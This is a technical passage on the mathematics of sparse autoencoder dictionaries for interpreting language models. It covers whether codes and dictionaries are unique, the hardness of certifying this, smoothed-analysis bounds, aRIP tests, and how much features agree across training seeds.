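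For the running example, s²/d is about 8.3, which suggests checking sets of eight or nine columns instead of 80, but this estimate leaves out constant factors that matter here. Since a random dictionary of this shape lacks the RIP of order 80, the algorithm would return "no" for every r. One could adapt it to measure only how much the columns shrink vectors, which is enough for uniqueness. The adapted test passes if no combination of r columns loses a fraction (r − 1)/79 or more of its squared length. In a random dictionary, a column and its nearest neighbours violate this condition for every r up to 30, so the test would need sets of more than 30 columns. There are already about 10⁷⁶ sets of 30, which is far fewer than the 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 but still too many to check.

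### How good is the low-degree evidence?

The step from the failure of low-degree polynomials to a long running time relies on a conjecture. Samuel Hopkins proposed its general form, which is that if low-degree polynomials cannot solve a problem that is symmetric under relabelling and contains some random noise, then no algorithm with a comparable running time can. Ding and colleagues use an informal version for "natural" problems because the formal one does not quite cover their matrices.

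The general low-degree conjecture is false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, used an error-correcting code to build a hidden structure that even polynomials of very high degree cannot detect, but that an algorithm can detect in time n^(O(log n)). In a variant for rectangular matrices, with a suitably adapted notion of symmetry, detection takes only polynomial time. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then refuted the standard polynomial-time version. In Mao's random graphs, any small set of edges looks exactly like independent coin tosses, but a test that multiplies certain entries and computes the rank of the resulting matrix detects the structure in time proportional to the size of the input, even after a small amount of noise is added.

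These counterexamples contain deliberately added algebraic structure, and none of them involves sparse vectors in a nullspace. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) discusses some older exceptions that fail as soon as the data contain noise. Ding and colleagues remove most, but not all, of each row's component along their hidden vector, which gives it some protection against such methods.

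Their theorem about polynomials still rules out a broad family of certifiers. Their prediction about all algorithms is now weaker, because low-degree failure no longer implies hardness even for symmetric, noisy problems. Buhai and colleagues still allow that such failures can be evidence of hardness. That seems right for certification, where nobody has found a faster method, but a single faster algorithm could overturn that evidence.

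### Adding noise to a dictionary

Another way to avoid the worst case is to add a little noise to any dictionary. If each entry receives independent noise from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the spark becomes 769, the largest value possible in 768 dimensions. A set of 768 columns is dependent only if its determinant is zero, and the determinant is a polynomial in the entries. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, so any given 768 columns have probability zero of being dependent. There are finitely many sets of 768 columns, so the probability that any of them is dependent is also zero.

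This makes the exact spark fragile. Noise in the tenth decimal place can give a dictionary with two identical columns full spark, but the two columns remain useless for telling codes apart. The important quantity is how short a combination of columns can be. The *smallest singular value* of a set of 80 columns is the length of the shortest combination whose squared weights add up to 1. If this value is at least τ for every set of 80, the dictionary has no near-witness below τ.

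Spielman and Teng developed smoothed analysis for questions of this kind. It takes the worst possible input, adds random noise of size σ, and measures how an algorithm or quantity behaves on average over that noise. The result holds around every possible input, so it doesn't depend on real inputs being random. Their survey *Smoothed analysis of algorithms* includes a theorem, proved with Sankar, that a slight random perturbation of any square matrix is unlikely to have a very large condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value.

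For a dictionary, the result must hold for about 6 × 10¹⁶⁹ sets of columns at once. A union bound, which adds the failure probabilities of all the sets, is enough. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry of an arbitrary dictionary, and consider one set of 80 columns.

If the squares of 80 weights add up to 1, at least one weight has absolute value 1/√80 or more. The combination is then at least as long as 1/√80 times the distance from that column to the span of the other 79. So it is enough to show that no column comes too close to the span of the others. The directions perpendicular to that span form a space of q = 768 − 79 = 689 dimensions, and the column's noise has an independent component in each of them. The Gaussian density in q dimensions is never greater than (2πσ²)^(−q/2), wherever its centre lies. Multiplying this by the volume of a ball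 of radius ρσ gives

P(distance ≤ ρσ) ≤ (eρ²/q)^(q/2).

For ρ = 8.5, this probability is about 10⁻¹⁸⁸. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose a set and one column in it, so the total chance of failure is below 10⁻¹⁵. It is this small despite the number of sets because failure requires a column to have small components in 689 directions at once. If no failure occurs, every set of 80 columns has a smallest singular value of at least 8.5σ/√80, or about 0.95σ.

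*Smoothed Analysis of Moore-Penrose Inversion* (Bürgisser and Cucker, 2010) gives a better constant. It bounds the smallest singular value of a rectangular matrix with Gaussian noise around any centre. For one set of 80 columns in 768 dimensions, the probability that the smallest singular value falls below 5σ is at most about 10⁻¹⁸¹. A union bound over all sets gives a failure probability of at most about 10⁻¹¹, so the simple argument's bound is weaker by roughly a factor of five.

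The next table applies the 5σ bound to a dictionary with unit-length columns. The noise vector added to each column has length about σ√768. The margin is the guaranteed smallest singular value after rescaling the columns to unit length, ignoring small differences in their lengths. The table's last column gives the largest reconstruction error at which any two codes for the same activation must lie within distance 1 of each other.

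| Length of noise per column | Cosine with original column | Margin | Largest permissible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.0018 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Noise only | – | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Slight noise therefore guarantees only a small margin. For the guarantee to be useful for an SAE with an error of 0.05, the noise would have to be two thirds as long as the columns. At the Pythia SAE's error of 0.41, even a completely random dictionary is not enough.

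The bound can nevertheless serve as a certificate. A researcher could add fresh Gaussian noise of length 0.01 to every column of the trained decoder. The researcher would then know, without examining any set of columns, that 40-sparse codes in the new decoder are unique, with about a 10⁻¹¹ chance of being wrong. Storing the decoder in 32-bit precision would not affect this result, because the rounding error is far smaller than the margin. The noise would change the reconstruction by about 1% of the length of the code, which is small compared with the SAE's existing error.

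This is consistent with the evidence that certification is hard. A certifier in Wang, Berthet and Plan's sense receives a finished matrix and must never be wrong, whereas the researcher knows where the noise came from and accepts a tiny risk of error. The researcher can therefore get exact code uniqueness at k = 40 with almost no effort, for a dictionary that is practically indistinguishable from the trained one. But this guarantee is of almost no use, because the noise leaves every practical ambiguity in place.

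### Are trained dictionaries typical?

SAE decoders are learned from data rather than drawn at random. Trained dictionaries often contain nearly opposite columns, so a test as simple as coherence can distinguish many of them from random ones. Bürgisser and Cucker mention the more general objection to average-case analysis that Gaussian inputs may be better behaved than those that occur in practice.

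The union bound needs noise of a known size that is independent of the underlying dictionary, and training does not provide this either. Gradient descent can lead many different random starting points towards nearly the same solution, which may leave very little of the initial randomness. The noise from the random order of the data depends on the decoder at each step and may be almost absent in some directions.

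Training could create near-witnesses systematically. If a model represents colour and shape separately but an SAE learns compound features, as in the example of coloured shapes, the SAE's dictionary would have sets of four columns that nearly cancel. Such a set resembles Ding and colleagues' hidden vector, except that a search through all sets of four columns would find it. A regularity among 60 or 80 features would be much harder to detect, and the random models give no reason to rule one out in a trained network.

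### Recovering a dictionary from random data

Assumptions about typical codes can also help with dictionary uniqueness. Finding the sparsest dictionary is NP-hard in the worst case, but several algorithms provably recover the dictionary that generated the activations if the codes are suitably random.

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries whose columns have small cosines. It relies on the tendency of two activations that share a feature to have a larger inner product than two that share none. If all cosines are at most μ/√d, the algorithm can handle on the order of √d/(μ log d) active features. For d = 768 and m = 4096, this expression is less than 5 even at the smallest coherence the Welch bound allows, ignoring an unspecified constant, whereas the Pythia SAE uses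 40 active features.

*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2015) gives an algorithm that goes beyond the square-root barrier. The algorithm forms a tensor, a table with more than two indices, from higher-order averages of the data, then breaks it into simple components to recover the dictionary's columns. When the number of columns is proportional to the dimension, the algorithm runs in polynomial time as long as the fraction of active features falls at least as fast as some fixed negative power of m. It also assumes that features seldom occur together.

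Decomposing a tensor is hard in the worst case, but *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2014) gives an efficient algorithm for tensors whose components have a little random noise added, even when there are many more components than dimensions. The noise makes the components recoverable, which is more useful than full spark. The guarantee still depends on the tensor having the assumed form, and a language model's activations may not provide such a tensor.

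The result closest to SAE practice is from Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They train an SAE whose biases control how often each feature is active, and prove that a simplified version learns, for every true feature, an SAE feature that points in almost exactly the same direction. The theorem assumes that the true features are independent Gaussian vectors and that each activation is an exact combination, with positive strengths, of at most a fixed number of them.

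They also prove a uniqueness result that doesn't need random features. Under their conditions on sparsity, feature strengths, co-occurrence and small cosines between features, any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and reproduces the same data must have nearly the same features, or split some of them into several parts. The proof shows that the matrix of codes is nearly invertible in a suitable sense, so a linear transformation of the data approximately recovers the features.

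The co-occurrence condition is the hardest to meet. It limits how often one feature is active when another is. With n true features, Chen and colleagues require that, for any two features, the fraction of inputs activating the first that also activate the second be much smaller than 1/√n. In synthetic tests with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three features active at a time, the recovery rate fell sharply as the largest such fraction approached 1/√n.

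For 4096 features, 1/√n is about 1.6%. Whenever one of the Pythia SAE's features is active, 39 of the other 4095 are too, so the fraction averages 0.95% over all possible partners. Since this average is more than half of 1.6%, the largest fraction cannot be much smaller than 1.6%, and related concepts will raise it much further. If the true features resemble the SAE's, the theorem does not apply to them.

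### "Hard only when it does not matter"

Results of this kind support an optimistic reading of worst-case hardness that Daniely, Linial and Saks (2012) put forward for clustering, the task of sorting data points into groups. Standard formulations of clustering are NP-hard, yet people cluster data all the time. Their paper, *Clustering Is Difficult Only When It Does Not Matter*, argues that the hard data sets are mostly those without a good clustering, and proves that in many cases an algorithm can find a good clustering efficiently if one exists. The corresponding claim for interpretability would be that a dictionary is easy to find and confirm whenever the network has clear, well-separated features, so failure would suggest that no clear dictionary exists.

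In *Clustering Is Easy When ....What?*, Ben-David (2015) reviewed the evidence for the clustering thesis and concluded that the thesis was still far from established. A theorem supports the thesis only if its condition plausibly holds for the data people want to cluster. Researchers should also be able to test the condition on a given data set, and the result should apply to commonly used algorithms. Many known theorems assume clusters much better separated than real ones.

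Similar objections apply to dictionary learning. Chen and colleagues' co-occurrence condition is easy to test by counting how often features occur together, but it is unlikely to hold for language, because related concepts tend to occur together. A network could have meaningful features that violate the condition, so failing it would not show that the dictionary was unimportant.

Certification poses a more direct problem for the optimistic thesis. By the smoothed bound, a random 768-by-4096 dictionary almost certainly keeps a margin of about 0.18 on every set of 80 columns, which is enough to make codes meaningful for a sufficiently accurate SAE. Uniqueness matters and holds for such a dictionary, but if the average-case evidence is right, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish large dictionaries of this kind from ones with a hidden near-witness.

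## Can tests on observed data replace a proof about every code?

A proof of code uniqueness has to cover supports that the Pythia SAE will never use. Its 512 million training tokens produce at most 512 million different supports, while there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features out of 4096. An ambiguity between supports that never occur does not mislead anyone reading the codes. A guarantee for most supports, or for those that real text produces, might therefore be enough.

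### Most supports instead of all

Calderbank, Howard and Jafarpour (2009), in *Construction of a Large Class of Deterministic Sensing Matrices*, require a matrix to nearly preserve the length of most randomly drawn k-sparse vectors, not all of them. They call this a statistical restricted isometry property. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) uses a stricter version, in which most sets of k columns must nearly preserve the length of every vector supported on them. A set of columns can satisfy the first version's length requirement for most vectors but fail the second's requirement for every vector. For example, if 80 columns are spread evenly over only 72 dimensions, some combinations of them cancel to zero, but a random combination almost always keeps its squared length to within about 15%.

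The stricter version follows from two easily computed quantities, which Tropp uses in *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries*. They are the mutual coherence and the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the dictionary can stretch a vector. For evenly spread dictionaries with coherence near 1/√d, most sets of up to roughly d/log d columns are well conditioned. The coherence certificate covers all sets, but only up to about √d columns.

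The constants make this theorem useless for the Pythia dictionary. Tropp's explicit bound covers sets of 80 columns only if the coherence is below about 0.0038. This is stricter than the ordinary certificate's requirement for every set of 80, which the Welch bound already shows the dictionary cannot meet. Tropp acknowledges that the new result becomes the better one only in quite high dimensions.

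If every one of the 4096 features had a nearly opposite partner, a random set of 80 would contain at least one such pair more than half the time. More generally, Schnass (2026) points out in *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* that random supports from a coherent dictionary are usually ill conditioned, so theorems about most supports fail too. Schnass's remedy is to discard every random support that contains a pair with a cosine above some threshold. The remaining supports are well conditioned with high probability if their size is at most of order d/log m. For a dictionary the size of Pythia's, however, Schnass's bound on the probability of failure is still above 1.

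Real supports are also not uniformly random. In *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, Ruetz and Schnass (2020) cut a photograph into patches and wrote each patch as a sparse combination of wavelets. Large wavelets appeared far more often than small ones. Their theorem lets each feature have its own frequency but requires frequent features to overlap less with the others. The model still assumes that features occur independently, apart from fixing the total number that are active, whereas related concepts in a text tend to occur together.

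### Checking the supports that occur

Someone who has the SAE and its data can use the encoder to list the supports, so they do not need a random model of them. Nelson and colleagues use this to define the *approximate restricted isometry property* (aRIP). Let S be the union of the supports of two independently drawn inputs. For the Pythia SAE, S has at most 80 features. The dictionary satisfies aRIP at level δ if, with probability 1 over the two inputs, the RIP inequalities hold with constant δ for every z whose nonzero entries all lie in S. The definition uses unions because the difference between two codes lies on the union of their supports. If δ is well below 1, two codes from the encoder can have similar reconstructions only if the codes are similar.

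aRIP restricts the dictionary more than it first appears to. Since the two inputs are independent, any two features that ever fire will occur together in some union. The cosine between them can then be at most δ in absolute value. A single pair of active features with a cosine of −0.99 therefore forces δ up to at least 0.99, however rarely the two features fire. The mutual coherence of the active features gives a lower limit on δ in moments.

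To measure how close a dictionary comes to aRIP, Nelson and colleagues take the table of inner products between the features in S, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, and so on, and compute

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (λᵢ − 1)².

The columns have length one, so the eigenvalues average 1 and R is their variance. R also equals the sum of a feature's squared cosines with the other features, averaged over the features in S. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R is about 79/768, or 0.103.

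For each input in their experiments, S is the set of 80 features with the largest encoder outputs in absolute value, before the encoder discards all but 40. These sets are not unions of two supports. The features ranked 41 to 80 are the closest competitors of those in the code, so the sets are probably harder than typical unions. The choice is sensible, but the average R over such sets doesn't directly estimate the δ in the definition.

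### What the penalty changed

Nelson and colleagues added R to the training objective as a penalty and compared four kinds of SAE:

- *Standard*: the encoder keeps the 40 largest entries.
- *Signed*: the encoder keeps the 40 entries largest in absolute value, so strengths can be negative and the dictionary no longer needs opposite columns.
- *Penalised*: the signed version with the aRIP penalty.
- *Multi-step*: the penalised version with an encoder that refines its code in five rounds.

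They trained each kind with several seeds, matched the features of each pair of SAEs by cosine similarity, and measured the overlap of the supports on the same inputs. Overlap is the number of features in both supports divided by the number in either. Two random supports of 40 features would have an overlap of about 0.005. They also computed codes from each trained dictionary with an independent solver, orthogonal matching pursuit, to separate the quality of the dictionary from the quality of the encoder. These are the results for Pythia-160M.

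| SAE | R | Squared error | Overlap, own encoder | Overlap, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Signed | 0.183 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Penalised | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Multi-step | 0.132 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The penalty brought R close to the value for random directions. The better-conditioned dictionary made the solver's codes more repeatable, with two seeds agreeing on roughly 26 of 40 features, up from 23. But it made codes from the SAE's own encoder less repeatable, and agreement fell from about 31 features to 28. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty instead raised the encoder's overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 and hardly changed the solver's.

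On synthetic data generated from 4096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the multi-step SAE reached an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for the standard one. The multi-step encoder produced this gain by cutting the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. The penalty contributed almost nothing. R was close to 0.10 for all four kinds of SAE, and adding the penalty to the signed version left its overlap at 0.487.

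In a harder synthetic test, where the true directions formed clusters, the multi-step SAE again had the highest overlap of the four (0.873), but it also had the highest R (0.230). The penalised SAE had a much lower R (0.095) but an overlap of only 0.497. R alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether two training runs will produce the same codes.

### Up to eight vanishing directions

R is an average over eigenvalues, but uniqueness depends on the smallest one. If it is zero, some combination of the features in S vanishes. To see how many zero eigenvalues a given R allows, let r be the rank of the table of inner products, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to |S|, and their squares sum to |S|(1 + R). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the first sum is at most r times the second, so

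r ≥ |S|/(1 + R).

With 80 features and R = 0.114, the rank is at least 71.8, so at least 72, and up to 8 eigenvalues could be zero. The bound is nearly attainable, since 80 unit vectors spread evenly over 72 dimensions have R = 0.111.

Nothing suggests that the Pythia features are this degenerate. Eighty random directions have nearly the same R as the Pythia features, and their smallest eigenvalue is typically about 0.46. But R cannot distinguish the two cases, because it rules out a zero eigenvalue only when R is below 1/79, or about 0.013. The argument behind the Welch bound shows that R averages at least 0.084 over all sets of 80 features, for any dictionary of this shape. A stronger penalty could therefore bring R below 0.013 only if the features that occur together were much closer to perpendicular than the rest.

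Reporting the smallest eigenvalue for each sampled set would fill this gap, and for 80 features the calculation takes a few milliseconds at most on a laptop. If the smallest eigenvalue is λ, any two codes on the set that both reconstruct an activation to within ε are at most 2ε/√λ apart. The penalised SAE has a typical error of 0.42, so with λ = 0.46 the codes could differ by up to 1.25, which is more than the length of the activation. At an error of 0.05, they could differ by at most 0.15.

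A low eigenvalue also comes with an eigenvector, a near-witness that shows which features nearly cancel. It would be best to compute these values on unions of two real supports, as the definition requires, and to report the lowest values as well as the average, because the average can look acceptable even if one set in a thousand is degenerate.

### Codes the encoder never produces

Even if every union of observed supports passed, an activation could have another code on a support that the encoder never uses. Calderbank and colleagues noticed the same gap in their statistical property. If it holds at order 2k, a given code and a *randomly chosen* second code almost certainly produce different vectors. The first code may still not be unique, because a random draw would almost always miss the one other code that produces the same vector. They therefore define a stronger property that requires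 most codes to be unique.

For exact reconstructions, a theorem by Tropp guarantees uniqueness one support at a time. It applies to a support T of k columns if T is well conditioned and the dictionary's coherence is small enough. A vector built from T with strengths drawn at random from a continuous distribution then almost surely has no other code with k or fewer features.

The proof uses the coherence only to show that no column outside T lies in the span of T. If that is true, any other set of k columns spans a different space, which meets the span of T in fewer than k dimensions. There are finitely many such sets, so their spans together cover zero volume within the span of T.

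This condition is easy to check directly, whatever the dictionary's coherence. For one support of the Pythia SAE, a researcher would confirm that the 40 columns are independent and then project each of the other 4056 columns onto their span, which takes about 125 million multiplications. If none of those other columns lies in the span, almost every code on that support is unique among all 40-sparse codes, including those on supports that never occur. The check can succeed even if the dictionary fails the spark criterion. The dictionary that Nelson and colleagues built to admit two equally good encoders correctly fails the check.

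Reconstruction error weakens this result considerably. Suppose the dictionary has nine features for coloured shapes and an activation contains a blue square with strength 1 and a red circle with strength 1.1. The features for blue circle and red square do not lie in the span of the two active features, so the support passes. Yet a blue circle and a red square, each with strength 1.05, reconstruct the activation to within 0.07, about 5% of its length. Such near-ties cover a positive volume, even though the exact ties they surround cover none. A researcher would therefore need to check both Tropp's condition, for exact codes on any support, and the smallest eigenvalue, for approximate codes on supports that occur.

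### The near-identifiability theorem

Nelson and colleagues prove that, if aRIP and certain other conditions hold, two independently trained SAEs learn nearly the same features and give every activation nearly the same code, up to the order and sign of the features. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, if δ, k and the data stay fixed. The result covers the uniqueness of the dictionary as well as the code, but only among SAEs that meet the conditions.

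In the proof, each support corresponds to a subspace, the k-dimensional space that its columns span. aRIP keeps the subspaces of different supports apart. If both SAEs reconstruct the data accurately, a subspace of the first SAE must nearly coincide with a subspace of the second. Two subspaces of the first SAE that share exactly one feature meet in a line along that feature. The matching subspaces of the second must meet in nearly the same line, which identifies the features one by one.

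Besides aRIP, the theorem places demanding conditions on the data. For every feature, there must be two observed supports that have only that feature in common. If a feature for Paris fired only when a feature for cities did, any two supports containing the Paris feature would also share the cities feature, and the condition would fail. A feature that fired on every input would make the condition fail for every other feature.

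The condition on accuracy is the hardest to meet. On almost every input, the error has to stay below a fixed limit proportional to ζ, a number that measures how varied the codes on a support are. When k codes that share a support in both SAEs are written as a k-by-k matrix, its smallest singular value must be at least ζ. With δ = 0, the limit is ζ/(24√k), or about ζ/152 for k = 40. If activations have length one, and ignoring the SAE's offset, ζ can hardly exceed 1, so the error would have to be below about 0.0066 even in the best case. The penalised Pythia SAE has a typical error of 0.42, which is 64 times as large.

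The successful synthetic run also fails the condition. Its squared error of 0.001 corresponds to an error of about 0.03, nearly five times the limit, yet its codes were almost perfectly repeatable. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but evidently far from necessary. The theorem shows that near-identifiability is possible in principle, but the evidence about the trained SAEs comes from comparing seeds.

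### What the formal proof checked

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the theorem in Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that one of their assumptions was too weak. They had assumed that each support of the first SAE has k sufficiently varied codes. The proof also requires the k corresponding inputs to share a support in the second SAE, which might divide them among many supports.

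They repaired this by assuming that the codes on each support fill a region of positive volume. The second SAE has at most 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, so at least one of them must receive a positive share of that region, and any such share contains k varied codes. This makes the theorem true again, but the proof guarantees only a tiny share. For the Pythia SAE's dimensions, their formula gives a ζ below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰, which makes the permissible error far too small for any computer to achieve in ordinary arithmetic.

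The Lean version takes ζ as given instead of doing this calculation. It checks that the explicit bounds follow from the stated conditions and shows that two of the original assumptions were unnecessary. It does not check the step from the repaired assumption to ζ, for which the paper gives an ordinary mathematical argument.

A proof assistant could check whether a particular SAE meets the conditions only if someone supplied the SAE and its data as part of the theorem. For SAEs with sparse columns, Mendoza-Smith likewise presents the uniqueness theorem as a motivation for the design rather than a certificate for the trained models. Nelson and colleagues also state that aRIP does not make the full RIP any easier to check, and that an SAE that satisfies aRIP may not have found the features that generated the data.

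### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a researcher fixes a threshold in advance, for example that the smallest eigenvalue on a union of two supports must be at least 0.2, and then tests n independent pairs of inputs. If a fraction p of all pairs would fail, the chance that all n pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

This is below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. So if no test fails, the researcher can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

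Ten thousand clean tests therefore put the failure rate below 0.03%. A rate of 0.03% among half a billion pairs of inputs would still mean about 150,000 failures. To lower that limit to one in a billion, the researcher would need three billion clean tests. No finite sample can show that the rate is exactly zero, which is what aRIP requires.

The tests must also be independent. Ten thousand activations form about 50 million pairs, but at most 5,000 pairs can be chosen without reusing an activation, so the simple bound is 0.06%, not one in 17 million. Neighbouring tokens from one document have related activations, so taking one token per document would be safer. The researcher should also use text that was not used in training, because the penalty lowers R specifically on the training data.

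A feature that fires on one input in a million will probably be absent from a sample of ten thousand, so the overall failure rate gives almost no information about it. The researcher could instead test each feature separately on a sample of inputs that activate it. If every feature passed all of about 1,130 tests, the researcher could be 95% confident that all 4096 features have failure rates below 1%. This would take about 4.6 million small eigenvalue calculations, which is easily feasible. It would be harder to find enough inputs that activate the rarest features.

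### Two sources of randomness

People often rely on randomised tests for important decisions. Cryptographic software, for instance, uses them to check that large numbers are prime. Each round uses a randomly chosen number to look for evidence that the candidate is composite. If the candidate is composite, at least half of the possible choices reveal this, so its chance of passing 50 rounds is below one in 10¹⁵.

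This bound holds for every composite number, even one that an adversary chose to fool the test, because the checker makes the random choices. In a test on observed text, the randomness comes from the text, so the 3/n bound holds only for new text from the same source. The researcher could control the randomness by testing random sets of 80 columns, but a dictionary may have only one dependent set among 6 × 10¹⁶⁹, and random sampling would practically never find it. The primality test avoids this problem because a theorem guarantees that, for any composite number, a large share of the possible random choices will reveal that it is composite.

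A similar guarantee for dictionaries is unlikely to exist. Suppose a fast randomised test never raised a false alarm and, in every dictionary with a dependent set of at most 2k columns, found one at least half the time. Since the problem is NP-hard, every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm of this kind. That would mean NP = RP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The noise certificate from smoothed analysis has an error bound that holds for every starting dictionary, but only because the researcher adds noise to the dictionary and certifies the slightly different one that results.

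Property testing is another way to get bounds that hold for every input. A property tester must accept inputs that have a property and reject those that are far from having it, but it may give either answer for inputs in between. *Testing Sparsity over Known and Unknown Bases* (Barman, Bhattacharyya and Ghoshal, 2016) applies this to sparse codes. Its tester works for any dictionary, uses a random projection of the vector being tested, and runs in polynomial time. It always accepts if the vector has an exact k-sparse code of length one. It rejects with high probability if every code with up to about k/ε² features leaves an error above ε.

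The gap between k and k/ε² makes the problem tractable. The absolute strengths in a k-sparse code of length one sum to at most √k. The vectors whose codes satisfy this weaker limit form a convex set, which is easy to search. Every point in that set is within ε of an average of about k/ε² of its corners, and each corner is a scaled column or its negative.

For the Pythia dictionary with ε = 0.41, the gap runs from 40 features to about 240, ignoring a constant factor. If ε is below about 0.23, the upper end exceeds 768, and the tester would never have to reject anything, because 768 independent columns can reconstruct any activation exactly. The tester also checks only whether a sparse code exists, not whether it is unique.

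Barman and colleagues have a second tester for data whose dictionary is unknown. It checks whether some dictionary with the RIP could give the data sparse codes, which again concerns existence and not uniqueness. The theorem requires (k/m)^(1/8) to be below 1/100, which at k = 40 means more than 4 × 10¹⁷ features.

Tests on observed data therefore remain the practical option, but their results depend on the data. A clean sample of English prose gives no bound for computer code or for text written to confuse the model, because such inputs may activate combinations of features that never occurred in the sample. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that the agreement between their SAEs would hold for inputs unlike the training data.

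## Do disagreeing training runs show that no unique dictionary exists?

The most direct test of whether a dictionary is unique is to train two SAEs that differ only in their random seed. The resulting dictionaries usually differ in a substantial share of their features, but this alone doesn't show that no unique dictionary exists. If the two fit the data equally well, neither is the unique best fit, though a third dictionary might fit better than both and could be unique. Whether the disagreement is evidence against such a dictionary depends on why the runs differ.

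### How much the runs disagree

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder columns. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

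Across nine training runs with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Some of these had clear meanings. For example, one fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

Song and colleagues reported a more encouraging result, an average matched cosine of 0.80 across three seeds for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M. This figure is an average similarity, not a share of features, and it comes from the training settings that scored best on the same measure. It is still far above chance, since a random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 others. The most common features agreed best, averaging 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the rarest.

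In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with k = 64 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable features harmed reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. On a GPT-2 with random weights, most features were unstable, so the training method does not by itself produce agreement between runs.

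*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared three seeds at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens, 64% of features at k = 64 had a match in both other runs, compared with 3% at k = 256.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because Gerasimov et al. and Lim et al. compare only decoder columns, whereas Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to agree. All three studies use a cosine of 0.7 as the threshold for a match. At that threshold, about half of one column's squared length lies outside the direction of the other, so even a feature counted as stable may differ noticeably between runs.

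### What has to go right for two runs to agree

A theorem by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, makes the missing premises explicit. It compares an SAE trained on a full data set with one trained on a random fraction of it, and proves that their features converge as the data grow if four conditions hold:

- both runs use the same architecture and objective;
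- the average loss on each data set approaches the true average loss;
- training approaches the lowest possible loss;
- all dictionaries with the lowest loss have the same features, up to order.

By the same reasoning, if two seeds disagree, at least one condition has failed or there is still too little data, and only the last condition concerns uniqueness. But if k is wrong, the best dictionary at that k may not be unique even though the best one at another k is.

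### Dictionaries that tie

Language gives some reason to expect exact ties. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, discuss features that form a hierarchy. Suppose a feature for cities, with direction a₁, is active whenever a feature for Paris, with direction a₂, is active. For any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

The right-hand side is a code in a different dictionary, whose Paris column tilts away from the cities column. On every input, both dictionaries give the same reconstruction with the same active features. If a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and λ = 1.1, the two Paris columns have a cosine similarity of only 0.67, so a comparison between seeds would count the feature as lost. The dictionary is not unique here, but the failure is mild because both versions of the Paris feature fire on the same inputs.

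Gerasimov and colleagues suggest a more serious ambiguity, in which different seeds may choose different columns to describe the same subspace. They found that unstable features concentrate in a smaller part of the activation space, and that this part is similar from run to run. To test whether this ambiguity could cause instability, they generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 8 active at a time and 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Every run recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionary that generated the data fails the spark criterion at k = 8 because so many of its columns lie in one plane.

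However, rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. If another run had placed just four features evenly around the plane, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them and would pass the 0.7 threshold. The runs must also have differed in how many features they placed in the plane, or in how far those features lay outside it. In GPT-2, the unstable features have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. Two runs could share a subspace that large and still have little else in common. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic test shows a possible mechanism but does not prove that it explains every unstable feature.

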